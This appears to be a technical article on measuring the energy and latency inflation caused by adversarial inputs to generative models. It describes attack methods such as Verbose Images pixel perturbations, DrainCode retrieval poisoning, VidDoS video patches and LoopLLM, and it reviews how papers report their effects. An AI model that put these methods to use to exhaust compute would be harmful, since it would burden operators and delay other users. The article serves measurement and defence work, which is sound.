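# Measuring energy and latency inflation from adversarial inputs to generative models

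## How generative models spend time and energy, and how an input can raise both

An energy-latency attack is an input that makes a machine-learning model use far more time and electricity than an ordinary input of the same size. The input can look harmless, like a short piece of text or a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. The model keeps running, but its operator pays for the extra computation and other users may have to wait. Generative models are convenient targets because they produce their output piece by piece, each piece requires another round of computation, and the length of the output isn't fixed in advance.

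Researchers usually express the damage as an inflation multiplier. They measure a quantity under attack and divide it by the same quantity for a benign baseline, which is the ordinary input or set of inputs used for comparison. The quantity can be delay in seconds, energy in joules, or the number of tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

### One caption from start to finish

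A vision-language model accepts images together with text. Its vision encoder first cuts the image into small square patches and converts them into visual tokens, which join the text tokens. Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, profiled five small models and found two ways of setting the number of visual tokens. InternVL3 and Gemma-3 resize every image to one internal resolution and always produce 265 visual tokens. The Qwen models work close to the original resolution, so their count runs from 73 tokens for an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 1,033 for one of 896 by 896. In both cases, changing the colours of some pixels doesn't change the number of input tokens, so any large increase in time or energy must come from a later stage.

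The model next processes the whole input in one pass, a phase called prefill. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model stores in an area of GPU memory called the KV cache and uses when processing later tokens. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, *A Matter of Stages*, 2026).

The second phase, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token per pass. The model cannot write the tenth word of a caption before the ninth, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The KV cache reduces the computation in each pass, because the model computes a key and a value only for the newest token and reads the others from memory. The cache takes up more memory with every token, and a GPU that handles several requests at once has to hold a cache for each of them.

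The two phases load the hardware differently. Prefill handles many tokens in parallel and keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. In decode, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, so the speed of the memory sets the pace. Zhan and colleagues captured the result in a simple formula for the time *t* that a request takes:

*t* ≈ (*a* × input tokens) + (*b* × output tokens) + *c*

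For Gemma-3-4B on a laptop GPU, the measured times were 0.74 milliseconds per input token (*a*), 12.46 milliseconds per output token (*b*) and 50 milliseconds of fixed overhead (*c*). With 300 input tokens, a ten-token caption would take about 0.4 seconds and a 500-token caption about 6.5 seconds. Across the five models, each additional output token took between 11 and 39 times as long as an additional input token. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) identifies a critical input length beyond which prefill takes longer than decode. A short question about one photograph will normally stay well below that length.

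The decode phase ends when the model selects the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or when the output reaches the maximum number of tokens set by the operator. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the EOS token.

Useful answers differ greatly in length, so a low limit on output would cut some of them short. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. One caption there needs 2 decoding steps and another needs 37, and two people's captions for the same picture need 2 and 16. Operators therefore commonly set one limit for all images, at least as long as the longest caption in the training data. An attacker can exploit the gap between the length of an ordinary caption and that limit.

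### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a GPU that draws a steady 300 watts for ten seconds uses 3,000 joules. When the power varies, the energy is the power summed over time (its integral). For a service that runs on several GPUs, Sun and colleagues add up the energy used by all of them, including idle time, when GPUs still draw power.

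An input could raise the energy of a request by making the GPU draw more power or run longer. Zhan and colleagues separated these effects on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and other devices, by giving the model InternVL3-1B the same 40 images with two different prompts. A request to describe the image produced 398 tokens on average, and a request for a one-word answer produced 3. Average power was 14.6 watts for the descriptions and 14.8 watts for the one-word answers, so almost all of the difference in energy came from time. On the laptop GPU, decode accounted for 86 to 97% of the energy across the five models.

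Power may have stayed this steady partly because the researchers ran the device in a 15-watt mode with its clock speeds locked, so both readings lie just under the ceiling. Power varies more on data-centre GPUs, where Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, describe prefill as a short phase at high power and decode as a long one at lower power. Decode still dominates energy use, by a margin that depends on the software. On an NVIDIA A100 with an input of about 1,000 tokens, they found that one output token used roughly 850 times the energy of one input token under vLLM, a program for serving language models efficiently. Under the plainer Hugging Face Transformers library, the ratio was only about 155 to 220, largely because input tokens used much more energy there.

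Output tokens dominate energy use, but energy is not proportional to their number. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy of a request into a fixed part, which covers prefill and setup, and a part that grows with each decoding step. In one experiment, 16 requests ran together on an NVIDIA H200 with the small model Llama-3.2-1B and inputs of about 4,000 tokens. When the output of each request rose about 51-fold, from 10 to 512 tokens, total energy rose about fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, so this metric can improve even when total energy rises.

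### Several requests on one GPU

Operators seldom run requests one at a time. Every decoding step has to read the model's weights, so they group requests into a batch that shares each reading. There are two main ways to manage a batch. With static batching, the next group of requests starts only when the longest request in the current group has finished. With continuous batching, the software checks after every step which requests have finished and gives their places to waiting ones.

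The online note *continuous batching* gives an example with three requests, here called A, B and C. Request A needs two seconds of prefill and then produces four tokens. B and C need one second of prefill each and produce two tokens and one token, respectively. Each decoding step takes a second. A fourth request, D, arrives at the start of the fourth second.

| Second | Static batching | Continuous batching |
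|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C in prefill | A, B and C in prefill |
| 2 | A in prefill, B and C wait | A in prefill, B and C wait |
| 3 | A, B and C write; C ends | A, B and C write; C ends |
| 4 | A and B write; B ends; D waits | A and B write; B ends; D in prefill |
| 5 | A writes; D waits | A and D write |
| 6 | A writes its last token; D waits | A writes its last token; D writes |

With static batching, D starts in the seventh second, although the GPU has had spare capacity since the fourth. The loss becomes serious when request lengths differ more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 10-token request batched with a 500-token one, where the short request's slot sits idle for 490 steps.

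Continuous batching recovers those steps, but a long request still takes up memory as its KV cache grows. According to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*, in the Transformers library documentation, the scheduler by default holds back new requests once less than 20% of the cache is free. If the cache fills completely, the software removes one active request, usually the oldest, and resumes it later. An attacker's long output can therefore delay co-located users (those whose requests share the GPU or its queue) with or without continuous batching, although the mechanism differs.

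### From sponge examples to Verbose Images

The study of such attacks began in June 2020, when Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues published *Sponge Examples*. They found that inputs of equal size can make a neural network use very different amounts of energy, and searched for the inputs that use the most with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the highest-energy inputs found so far. On language tasks, they raised energy by up to 200 times and latency by up to 70 times. Causes included longer outputs and text that splits into unusually many tokens. Image classifiers, which do a nearly fixed amount of work per image, were much harder to slow down, and their energy use rose by at most 8%. In 2022, Chen and colleagues attacked image captioning models, where the image does influence the amount of work. Their method, NICGSlowDown, alters an image so that the EOS token becomes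 less likely. The captioning models of that time were small, and Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger models in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*.

Verbose Images is the running example here because its set-up is typical and unusually well documented. Gao and colleagues start from an ordinary image and let the model caption it. They then calculate how to shift the pixels so that the EOS token becomes less probable at every position of the output, and repeat this 1,000 times. They change no colour value by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 256. Two further terms in the calculation make the model's word choice less certain and its output more varied, since captions that begin in the usual way tend to stop at the usual point. The main experiments assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights. For one photograph,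 the model BLIP originally wrote "A cat looking at a television screen turned on." After the alteration, it produced a long, rambling caption that mentioned bears, a mini guitar, pizzas and a truck with a leopard.

The researchers tested four open models:

- BLIP, with 224 million parameters
- BLIP-2, built on a language model with 2.7 billion parameters
- InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, both built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna

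The researchers drew 1,000 images each at random from MS-COCO and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set the maximum output length to 512 tokens and ran every experiment on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. The models chose their words partly at random, so the same image could yield captions of different lengths, and the researchers reported averages over three runs. For each image they recorded the output length, response time and energy use, which they read through NVML, NVIDIA's software interface for monitoring its GPUs. They compared the verbose images with the originals, images with random noise, and images made by the two older methods.

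These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the results are now of historical interest. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work, which covers newer vision-language and reasoning models, attacks that need only a text prompt, and attacks that draw tool-using agents into long chains of calls. Reporting practices have changed less, and Gu and colleagues find that results are often impossible to compare because some researchers count tokens or arithmetic operations while others measure seconds or joules.

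The same figure can be described as measuring different things, even within one paper. The abstract of *NICGSlowDown* gives 483.86% as the largest increase in latency, but the introduction gives it as the increase in decoding steps and puts the largest increases in latency at 198.76% on a CPU and 290.40% on a GPU. The survey by Gu and colleagues repeats the abstract's version. Figures can also differ in form and in the quantity measured. An increase of 483.86% is a multiplier of 5.8, whereas the best-known figure for Verbose Images, 7.87, is already a multiplier and refers to output length. A reported "8 times" is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured and whether another laboratory would find the same.

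## Token count as a measure of cost

The number of output tokens is the easiest measure to collect. The program that runs the model already has the count, so a researcher doesn't need to measure power or keep the machine free of other work. The count also hardly depends on the hardware. A laptop and a data-centre GPU running the same model with the same settings should produce captions of about the same length, although the laptop takes far longer. For a customer who pays by the token, a higher count also means a higher bill.

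For the operator, token count is a proxy for time and electricity. Gao and colleagues justified the proxy for verbose images by plotting latency and energy against output length. They found both relations approximately linear, and designed their attack to maximise length alone. They report all three quantities for each model on MS-COCO, so the proxy can be checked. Each multiplier below is the value for verbose images divided by the value for the original images.

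| Model | Output tokens, original → verbose | Length multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 → 318.7 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 42.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 → 226.7 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 → 140.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 → 321.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

For InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the length multiplier predicts the energy and latency multipliers to within about 10%. For BLIP-2, it overestimates both by roughly a quarter. For BLIP, the latency multiplier is well below the length multiplier and the energy multiplier is well above it, since the average power implied by the figures rose from about 45 to 79 watts. Some of the gap in latency may be measurement noise. BLIP took 0.21 seconds on original images and 0.17 seconds on images with random noise, with almost the same number of tokens. Using 0.17 seconds as the baseline would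 raise the latency multiplier from 24 to 30.

A token count is much less useful for comparing models. Under attack, BLIP and MiniGPT-4 wrote captions of nearly equal length (319 and 321 tokens), but BLIP used 5.1 seconds and 407 joules, while MiniGPT-4 used 67.1 seconds and 2,113 joules. The length multiplier was also far larger for BLIP, even though the attack added less energy per image on BLIP (397 joules) than on MiniGPT-4 (1,784 joules).

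Small differences in output length can also fail to show up in measured latency and energy. In one test on ImageNet, Gao and colleagues doubled the permitted change in each colour value, from 8 steps to 16. BLIP-2's captions became 9% longer, but latency fell by 7% and energy by 4%.

### A fixed cost and a cost per step

A linear relation need not be a proportional one. If a request has a fixed cost before any output appears, doubling the number of tokens less than doubles the total. Vellaisamy and colleagues express this as

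*E*(*N*) = *E*<sub>fixed</sub> + *N* × *E*<sub>step</sub>

Here *E*(*N*) is the energy of a whole batch in which every request produces *N* tokens. *E*<sub>fixed</sub> covers prefill and setup, and *E*<sub>step</sub> is the energy of one decoding step for the whole batch. To control *N* exactly, the researchers fed the models random tokens and disabled stopping at the EOS token. They read the GPU's cumulative energy counter before and after each run.

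The two totals from their experiment with 16 requests to Llama-3.2-1B on an H200, 1,190 joules for 10 output tokens per request and 5,930 joules for 512, are enough to solve for both terms:

*E*<sub>step</sub> = (5,930 − 1,190) / (512 − 10) ≈ 9.4 joules

*E*<sub>fixed</sub> = 1,190 − (10 × 9.4) ≈ 1,096 joules

Each step produces 16 tokens, one per request, so an additional token uses about 0.59 joules. The fixed part accounts for 92% of the energy in the short run and 18% in the long one. Average energy per token falls from 7.46 joules in the short run to 0.72 in the long one because the short run spreads the energy used to read 16 long inputs over only 160 output tokens.

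Dividing the fixed energy by the step energy gives a convenient number, *k*, the fixed cost expressed in decoding steps. In this example *k* is about 116. The energy multiplier of an attack is then

(*k* + tokens under attack) / (*k* + tokens in the baseline)

which gives (116 + 512) / (116 + 10), or 5.0, for a 51-fold rise in tokens. When *k* is small compared with the baseline output, the energy multiplier stays close to the length multiplier. A large *k* pulls it down towards 1.

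The same calculation explains why energy was nearly proportional to token count in Verbose Images. The MS-COCO figures give *k* values of about 3, 7 and 6 tokens for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, so these models did little computation before generating their first token. For BLIP, the calculation gives a negative fixed energy because energy per token rose under attack from 0.95 to 1.28 joules. A model that adds a constant energy per step to a fixed amount cannot describe that increase.

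The value of *k* belongs to the situation as much as to the model. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the same model on the same GPU with other inputs and batch sizes, and the energy multiplier for the same 51-fold increase in tokens varied ninefold:

| Requests in the batch | Input tokens per request | Energy at 10 output tokens | Energy at 512 output tokens | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
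| 1 | 512 | 24 J | 1,117 J | 46 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 352 J | 3,158 J | 9.0 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 1,190 J | 5,930 J | 5.0 |

The linear model is rough for short outputs. The researchers fitted a straight line to measurements at 10, 128 and 512 tokens. It overestimated the 10-token energy by 39% in the single-request setting and underestimated it by about 28% for two larger models in batches of 16. Ordinary captions are often around ten tokens long, so these errors affect the benign energy, which is the denominator of the multiplier. Measuring this baseline is safer than calculating it from a fitted line.

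### Why later tokens cost more

The step energy is not quite constant either. Each step has to read the growing KV cache from memory, so it has slightly more to read than the one before. Suppose a step costs *a*, plus a small amount *b* for every token already in the context. Producing *N* tokens after an input of *S* tokens then costs approximately

*aN* + *bSN* + *bN*²/2

The middle term means that each output token requires more computation after a long input. The last term grows with the square of the output length, so it is negligible for a caption but can dominate for an output of many thousands of tokens.

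The size of *b* depends on the design of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that uses the cache. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) measured it on an A100 in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*. They had four models generate 200 tokens after inputs of different lengths and excluded prefill from the energy reading. The table shows how much the energy per output token changed when the input grew from 128 to 1,800 tokens, and how much it changed between about the 50th and the 950th token of one long output after a 128-token input.

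| Model | Attention design | Longer input | Later in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | separate keys and values for every attention head | +17.9% | +9.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | separate keys and values for every attention head | +17.0% | +5.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | several heads share keys and values | +3.6% | +2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | shared, and only a limited window of earlier tokens | +3.3% | +1.0% |

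For OPT-1.3B, energy per token rose from 1.60 to 1.88 joules, or about 0.17 joules for every 1,000 tokens of context. Latency per token stayed almost flat in all four models, so the extra energy does not show up in response times. The contrast between the designs is clear, but the small percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Gemma used 2.33 joules per token in this experiment and 3.67 in the same researchers' batching experiment, with the same input length and a single request in both.

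For outputs of a few hundred tokens, cache growth changes an energy multiplier by a few per cent. The effect can be much larger for attacks that produce thousands of tokens. Vellaisamy and colleagues extended some runs to 8,192 output tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B, energy per token rose from 0.34 joules at 128 tokens to 1.60 joules at 8,192, so a 64-fold increase in tokens raised total energy about 300-fold. The trend is more reliable than the absolute values, because the measurements behind the fitted line imply about 0.43 joules per token for the same 128-token setting.

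Ordinary requests show a similar effect. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task for Qwen 3 32B, running in vLLM on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. Conversation averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules per response. Problem solving with step-by-step reasoning averaged 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules, which is 11 times the tokens and 23 times the energy. At the same batch size, each token used 0.209 joules in conversation and 0.312 joules in problem solving. The rest of the gap arose because the long responses filled the memory, so fewer of them fitted into a batch.

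A token multiplier therefore overstates the rise in energy use when the fixed energy use is large and the outputs are short, and understates it when the outputs are very long.

### Input tokens and image tokens

Some researchers and providers add input and output tokens together, which makes sense only if the two take about the same resources to process. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, measured the energy used for each by Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, one request at a time. They used 10,000 conversations in which the user's last message was a thank-you, and limited replies to 256 tokens. To separate the energy used to process input from the energy used to generate output, they ran each conversation ten times with a single output token and ten times in full, after five warm-up runs, and subtracted the average energy of the single-token runs from that of the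 full runs.

Their fitted formulas, converted to joules, give about 0.22 joules for an input token and 7.7 joules for an output token, or 35 times as much. Each input token also adds about 0.001 joules to every output token, because the model attends to it again at each later step. With 1,000 input tokens, this raises the energy per output token by 13%. After about 210 output tokens, the energy an input token has added in this way equals the energy first used to process it.

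The ratio of 35 does not apply generally. Ruf and Detyniecki's ratios were much higher and depended on the serving software. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) calculates the ratio from a model's architecture and a GPU's memory bandwidth, and gets 285 when the GPU handles one request and 13 when it handles 70 at once. When an attack lengthens only the output, a combined count of input and output tokens also understates the growth in output, because it includes the unchanged input both before and after the attack. If the input is 1,000 tokens and the output grows from 10 to 300, the total rises by only 29%.

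Images also make token count a less accurate measure of cost, because the vision encoder has to run before prefill. In *Modality Inflation*, Moghadampanah, Rezaei Shahmirzadi and colleagues (2025) isolated the encoder's effect on an A100. They gave four vision-language models an image and a prompt, gave the underlying language models a text with exactly as many tokens, and limited the output to one token. The requests with images used 17 to 94% more energy. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest increase, 94%, and its latency rose by 179%. LLaVA-OneVision had the smallest, 17%, although it processed 3,715 input tokens.

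However, LLaVA-OneVision's large number of tokens made prefill use more energy, at 96 joules against 8 joules in InternVL3. Decoding energy differed much less between the models. An adversarial image normally has the same dimensions as the original, so encoding and prefill use the same energy for either image and belong to the fixed part of the request. An attack that lengthens captions by the same factor on both models should therefore produce a smaller energy multiplier on LLaVA-OneVision.

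### Two attacks whose figures diverge

Papers sometimes report that an attack increases token count, latency and energy by very different amounts. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that more work need not take proportionally more time, because memory traffic, batching or the overhead of launching GPU operations can determine the running time. However, two of the widest gaps in that survey result in large part from how the original papers summarise their tables.

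Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DrainCode*, attacked programming assistants that look up existing code before they write. The attacker plants snippets containing a meaningless-looking comment in the collection that the assistant searches, and the model then writes much more code than the task needs. The introduction gives the effect as 3 to 10 times the output length, 85% more latency and 49% more energy, and Gu and colleagues repeat these figures. Taken together, they suggest that a tenfold output costs the operator only half as much energy again. The results for individual models, on the two programming benchmarks RepoEval and Odex, say otherwise:

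| Model and benchmark | Output tokens | Length multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen-7B, RepoEval | 457 → 995 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeekCoder-7B, RepoEval | 314 → 1,024 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekCoder-7B, Odex | 83 → 890 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| InternLM2-7B, Odex | 86 → 997 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B, Odex | 48 → 852 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
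| CodeQwen-7B, Odex | 37 → 866 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

The increases of 85% and 49% are both from CodeQwen-7B on RepoEval, where the output only slightly more than doubled. The abstract describes them as the attack's largest, but on Odex the same model's latency rose by 1,348% and its energy use by 1,500%. For DeepSeekCoder-7B on Odex, output length, latency and energy use all grew about tenfold.

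Token count and latency still diverge in some cases. Under attack on Odex, InternLM2-7B wrote nearly 12 times as many tokens but took only 4 times as long, because its baseline was slow. Without an attack, it took 10.1 seconds to write 86 tokens, while DeepSeekCoder-7B wrote 83 tokens in 3.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference in speed. They also report two latencies for the attacked InternLM2, 40.6 seconds in one table and 50.6 seconds in another, for what should be the same experiment.

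Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VidDoS*, attacked models that answer questions about video. They trained a small patch that an attacker can paste into the corner of every frame, and asked questions with very short answers, such as whether a driver should take over from an automated car. The abstract reports over 205 times the tokens and over 15 times the latency. The results for two sets of driving videos, BDDX and D²-City, are as follows:

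| Model and videos | Output tokens | Token multiplier | Latency in seconds | Latency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B, BDDX | 2 → 411 | 206 | 0.38 → 11.47 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, BDDX | 2 → 395 | 197 | 0.16 → 15.57 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, D²-City | 2 → 255 | 127 | 0.73 → 10.66 | 15 |

The 205 comes from Video-LLaVA on BDDX, where latency rose 30-fold. The 15 appears to be a number of seconds misreported as a ratio. For Qwen3-VL on BDDX, Tang and colleagues list an added latency of 15.41 seconds in the table but describe the increase as 15.5 times in the text. They do the same for the other datasets. On D²-City, for example, they report 9.93 additional seconds as "9.9×", although the measured ratio is 14.6. They did not report energy, so none of these figures can be read as an energy multiplier.

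With the correct ratios, the gap between the token and latency multipliers is still wide, and the fixed time per request explains it. Qwen3-VL needed 39 milliseconds for each additional token on both sets of videos. By the same calculation as before, the fixed time was about 0.08 seconds on BDDX (*k* = 2 tokens) and 0.65 seconds on D²-City (*k* = 17 tokens). Because the baseline answer is only two tokens long, the extra half second of fixed time on D²-City is enough to reduce the latency multiplier from 97 to 15.

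### Errors in counting

All of this assumes a correct count, which for estimating energy and latency is the number of decoding steps the model performed. Researchers who count something else, usually because they have only the finished text, can be wrong by a large factor.

Word count is a poor substitute for token count. A common rule of thumb equates one token with 0.75 words or four characters, but *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) finds that the relation varies considerably with the kind of text and with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Adversarial images can make a model write rare words or fragments that split into more tokens than ordinary prose, so the error may not cancel out when the attacked output's length is divided by the normal output's length. If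 a normal caption has 12 words and 16 tokens, and the attacked one has 240 words and 480 tokens, the multiplier is 20 by words and 30 by tokens.

Software that converts tokens back into text usually drops special tokens such as the EOS token, so re-tokenizing the displayed answer undercounts the output. Missing one EOS token hardly matters, but *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes an adversarial image designed to make a model produce a long output of which the user sees only a part. The paper therefore reports total and visible length separately. In a test on Qwen2.5-VL with a colour change of at most 8 steps, the attack never succeeded, and the total and visible lengths were almost equal, at 164 and 163 tokens. When such an attack succeeds, the visible length leaves out the hidden tokens that the attack added.

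Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, create the same problem without an attack. Most large providers withhold the full reasoning but charge for it as output, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which gives an example of a single request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. The visible answer can be much shorter. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) tested models that had to respond to Bengali texts with emojis. Grok-4-Fast used an average of 295 output tokens to produce 2.6 emojis, while seven other systems used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. If an attack lengthened only the reasoning, a count based on the visible answer would give a multiplier of 1. The provider's usage record includes the hidden tokens, but the person measuring has to trust that number.

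Finally, models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* compares several tokenizers on identical passages and finds that the highest count is 1.22 times the lowest for English and more than 5 times the lowest for Tamil and Khmer. Counts can also differ between versions of the same model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports 3.1 characters per English token for Claude 4.7 and 4.8, against about 4.2 to 4.8 for other models, including earlier versions of Claude. At those rates, a 1,000-character English answer would be about 320 tokens in Claude 4.7 and 4.8 and 210 to 240 in the other models.

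Token counts remain hard to compare across languages even after conversion to characters or bytes, because the two units can give opposite results. *Two Emojis of Difference* finds that Bengali needs fewer tokens per byte than English but twice as many per character, because a Bengali character takes up more bytes. Within a single model, the tokenizer affects both the baseline and the attacked output, so most of its effect cancels out if the language and style stay the same. An attack that produces 500 tokens on each of two models, however, may have produced quite different amounts of text, because the effect does not cancel between models.

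## Latency for the attacker's request and for other users

An operator can measure waiting time directly instead of estimating it from token counts. The result depends on when timing starts and stops and on whose request is timed. Gao and colleagues timed the attacker's own request, which contained the verbose image. Other users of the same server may notice almost no delay or may wait for minutes.

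### One request on a timeline

Time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending a request to receiving its first output token. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, divide it into the wait for the scheduler and the time for prefill. (They are a different group from the one behind DrainCode.) Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the tokens that follow. End-to-end latency runs until the last token arrives. For an answer of *N* tokens,

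end-to-end latency = TTFT + (*N* − 1) × TPOT

Zhan and colleagues' timings for Gemma-3-4B on a laptop GPU can serve as an example. Suppose a request with 300 input tokens first waits 0.1 seconds in a queue.

| Event | 10-token caption | 500-token caption |
|---|---|---|
| Request joins the queue | 0 s | 0 s |
| Prefill begins | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| First token arrives (TTFT) | 0.38 s | 0.38 s |
| Last token arrives (end-to-end latency) | 0.50 s | 6.60 s |
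| Average gap between tokens (TPOT) | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms |

The longer caption has 50 times as many tokens and 13 times the end-to-end latency, but the same TTFT and TPOT. An attack that only lengthens the output cannot delay its own first token, because the server produces that token before the extra ones. Measuring only TTFT on this request would therefore show no effect.

Reasoning models are an exception when the provider hides the reasoning. The first visible token then arrives only after the reasoning ends, so longer reasoning raises the TTFT that the client measures.

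Because TPOT is an average, it can hide a long pause. If an answer has 100 gaps, of which 99 last 30 milliseconds and one lasts five seconds, TPOT is about 80 milliseconds. Text that flowed steadily but a little slowly could have the same TPOT, but here the user sees the text stop for five seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore also record inter-token latency, the length of each individual gap.

### What distorts the clock

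A program gives work to a GPU by placing it in a queue, and continues without waiting for the result. If the program stops its timer straight away, it measures only the time taken to hand over the work. To time the work itself, the program has to wait for the GPU to finish (synchronise) before starting the timer and again before stopping it. Without this, the error is usually small for a complete answer, because the program has to wait for each new token before deciding whether to continue. The error can be large for a single stage, such as the vision encoder or prefill, and the missing time is then counted in the next stage.

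The first request after a start is often slow, since the software may still be loading weights, reserving memory or choosing the fastest routines for the GPU. If the benign input runs first, this cold start increases its measured latency and makes the attack's latency multiplier too small. For example, if a benign caption takes 0.4 seconds and an attacked one takes 20 seconds, the multiplier is 50, but a two-second cold start on the benign caption would reduce it to about 8. Averaging over a thousand images would make the error negligible. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, ran warm-up requests before measuring.

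Their short baseline latencies are still as uncertain as those Gao and colleagues reported for BLIP. BLIP-2 took 0.55 seconds on original ImageNet images and 0.43 seconds on images with random noise. Their attack, which alters the image and the text prompt together, multiplies latency by 37 relative to the first baseline and by 47 relative to the second.

Timing a request from the user's side adds delays that have nothing to do with the model. Half a second of network time would turn the multiplier of 50 in the example above into 23, because 20.5 seconds is 23 times 0.9 seconds. Ni and colleagues separated the components in their server tests by recording several moments for each request:

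| Quantity | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing delay | request joins the queue | a GPU takes the request |
| Service time | a GPU takes the request | the GPU becomes free |
| Response time of the queue | request joins the queue | the GPU becomes free |
| End-to-end latency of the service | user submits the request | response is complete |

Only the last of these includes checks the service runs before queuing a request. When the researchers added a safety filter on a separate GPU, the end-to-end latency of ordinary requests rose by 24% for Qwen2.5-VL and 21% for BLIP-2.

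The program that sends the test requests can also hide queueing. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it sends the fewest requests when the queue is longest. Wang and colleagues, in their main experiments, and Ni and colleagues, in their server tests, let ordinary requests arrive at random times regardless of how busy the server was. Requests that time out can cause a similar error. They have no end-to-end latency, so the mean latency of completed requests can fall as the service gets worse.

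Percentiles describe the slowest requests, known as the tail, better than a mean does. Half of all requests are faster than P50 (the median), 95% are faster than P95, and 99% are faster than P99. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary users of Qwen3-8B had a mean TTFT of 1.8 seconds under attack, but a P99 of 58 seconds. In another, with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the mean was 1.07 seconds, higher than the P99 of 0.56 seconds. This can happen when fewer than 1% of requests wait extremely long. If 99% of them waited 0.1 seconds, the rest would have to wait about 97 seconds on average to produce that mean. The P99 alone would not have shown these long waits. It also needs a large sample, since among 100 requests it is roughly the time of the slowest one.

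### Other users while memory is free

Wang and colleagues tested how much long outputs delay other users on the same GPU. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM with a batch size of 16 on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. Between 50 and 75% of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that delays the end-of-sequence (EOS) token by making the model repeat itself. Normal users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%.

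The small change in TTFT follows from continuous batching, because a long request holds up only one place in the batch. Wang and colleagues express this as an upper bound. For a batch with *B* places, one long request raises the mean TTFT of other users by no more than

(prefill time of the long request) / *B*

With 16 places and a prefill time of 100 milliseconds, the formula gives 6.25 milliseconds. The formula does not include the length of the attacker's output, so by this measure a request with 10,000 output tokens is no worse for other users than one with 100.

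The bound holds only if the server has spare capacity, meaning that its utilisation is below 1 − 1/*B* (94% for 16 places), and the KV cache has room for new requests. Output length affects both conditions. The average number of places that long requests occupy is their arrival rate multiplied by their duration. If one arrives every ten seconds and runs for a minute, they occupy six of the 16 places. If each runs for 160 seconds, they occupy all 16, and the bound no longer applies. The derivation is approximate and concerns only the mean, so it does not bound P99.

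Continuous batching does not protect TPOT in the same way. Each decoding step reads the KV caches of the whole batch, so a long request slows the step for every request in the batch. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by timing the individual GPU routines. The routine that reads the cache took longer as the cache filled, while the others hardly changed.

An extra 5 milliseconds per token adds one second to a 200-token answer. The rise in TTFT adds only about 9 milliseconds, which is 5.7% of the 0.15 seconds that the researchers measured for this model without an attack in their main experiments. If 5 milliseconds is a 7% rise in TPOT, the baseline is about 70 milliseconds. However, the main experiments give a baseline of 35 milliseconds for the same model without an attack, and the same rise from there would be 14%.

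The 7% figure is not an upper limit. In the main experiments, an attack called Engorgio raised ordinary users' TPOT by 38% on Qwen3-8B, although the cache never became full enough for vLLM to have to remove a request. Mean TTFT did not rise.

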